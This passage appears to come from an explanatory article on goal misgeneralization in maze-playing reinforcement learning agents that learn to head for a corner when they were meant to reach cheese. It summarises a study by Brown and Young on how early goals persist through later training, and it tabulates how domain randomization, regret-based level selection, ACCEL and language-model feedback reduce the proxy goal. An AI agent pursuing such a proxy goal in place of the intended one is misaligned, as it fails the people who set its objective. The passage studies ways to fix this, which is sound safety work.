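The language-model method intervenes late, when the agent may already be heading for the corner. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives some reason to expect early habits to persist. Brown and Young trained agents in 8×8 mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, then trained most of them on a second object. Afterwards they let each agent choose between pairs of objects, running each of the 276 pairs 100 times.

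After the second stage, the agents still favoured features of the first object, even those the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned much less about the second object's other feature. By analogy, an agent that first learned to go to the corner might learn less about cheese in later training if the cheese is still in or near the corner. Brown and Young tested colours and shapes, not locations, and they didn't try to remove a preference by making it lower the agents' reward. Their results are a reason to introduce levels with the cheese away from the corner early in training, but they don't show that introducing them later can't work.

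### What the designer has to know

The approaches differ in how much they require the designer to know or provide:

| Approach | What the designer must provide | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider training region | Knowledge that the cheese's position should vary | Original Procgen agents | Improves gradually with region size |
| Domain randomization | A level generator that often separates cheese and corner | New 13×13 maze | Needs about 10% distinguishing levels |
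| Regret-based selection | A generator that sometimes separates them, and a correct reward there | New 13×13 maze | Works at 1%, in some versions far lower |
| ACCEL with edits that move the cheese | An editing rule that can separate them, and a correct reward there | New 13×13 maze | Works at 0% |
| Language-model feedback | The ability to build and observe the mazes that the model suggests | New agents in the Procgen maze | Helps with most regions from 2×2 upwards |

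Regret-based selection requires the designer to know the least about the proxy. The designer doesn't have to suspect that the agent is heading for the corner or recognise a level that distinguishes the corner from the cheese, but must have a generator that can produce such a level. An editing rule that moves the cheese builds in more knowledge, though a designer could let the edits move every object without knowing which one matters. The language model can suggest proxies the designer hasn't thought of, but someone still has to choose among them.

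None of these methods is enough if the designer can't produce any distinguishing levels before the agent is in use. For that case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work on agents that notice an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do, though asking has a downside.

The 10% and 1% thresholds come from the new maze and may not hold for the Procgen game. Regret-based selection would also be harder to apply to the 5×5 agent than its many off-corner training mazes suggest, because the agent already reached the cheese in practically all of them. Its regret there was close to zero, so an adversary limited to those mazes would have had little to select. The adversary would need mazes with cheese outside the 5×5 block to find the agent's failures.
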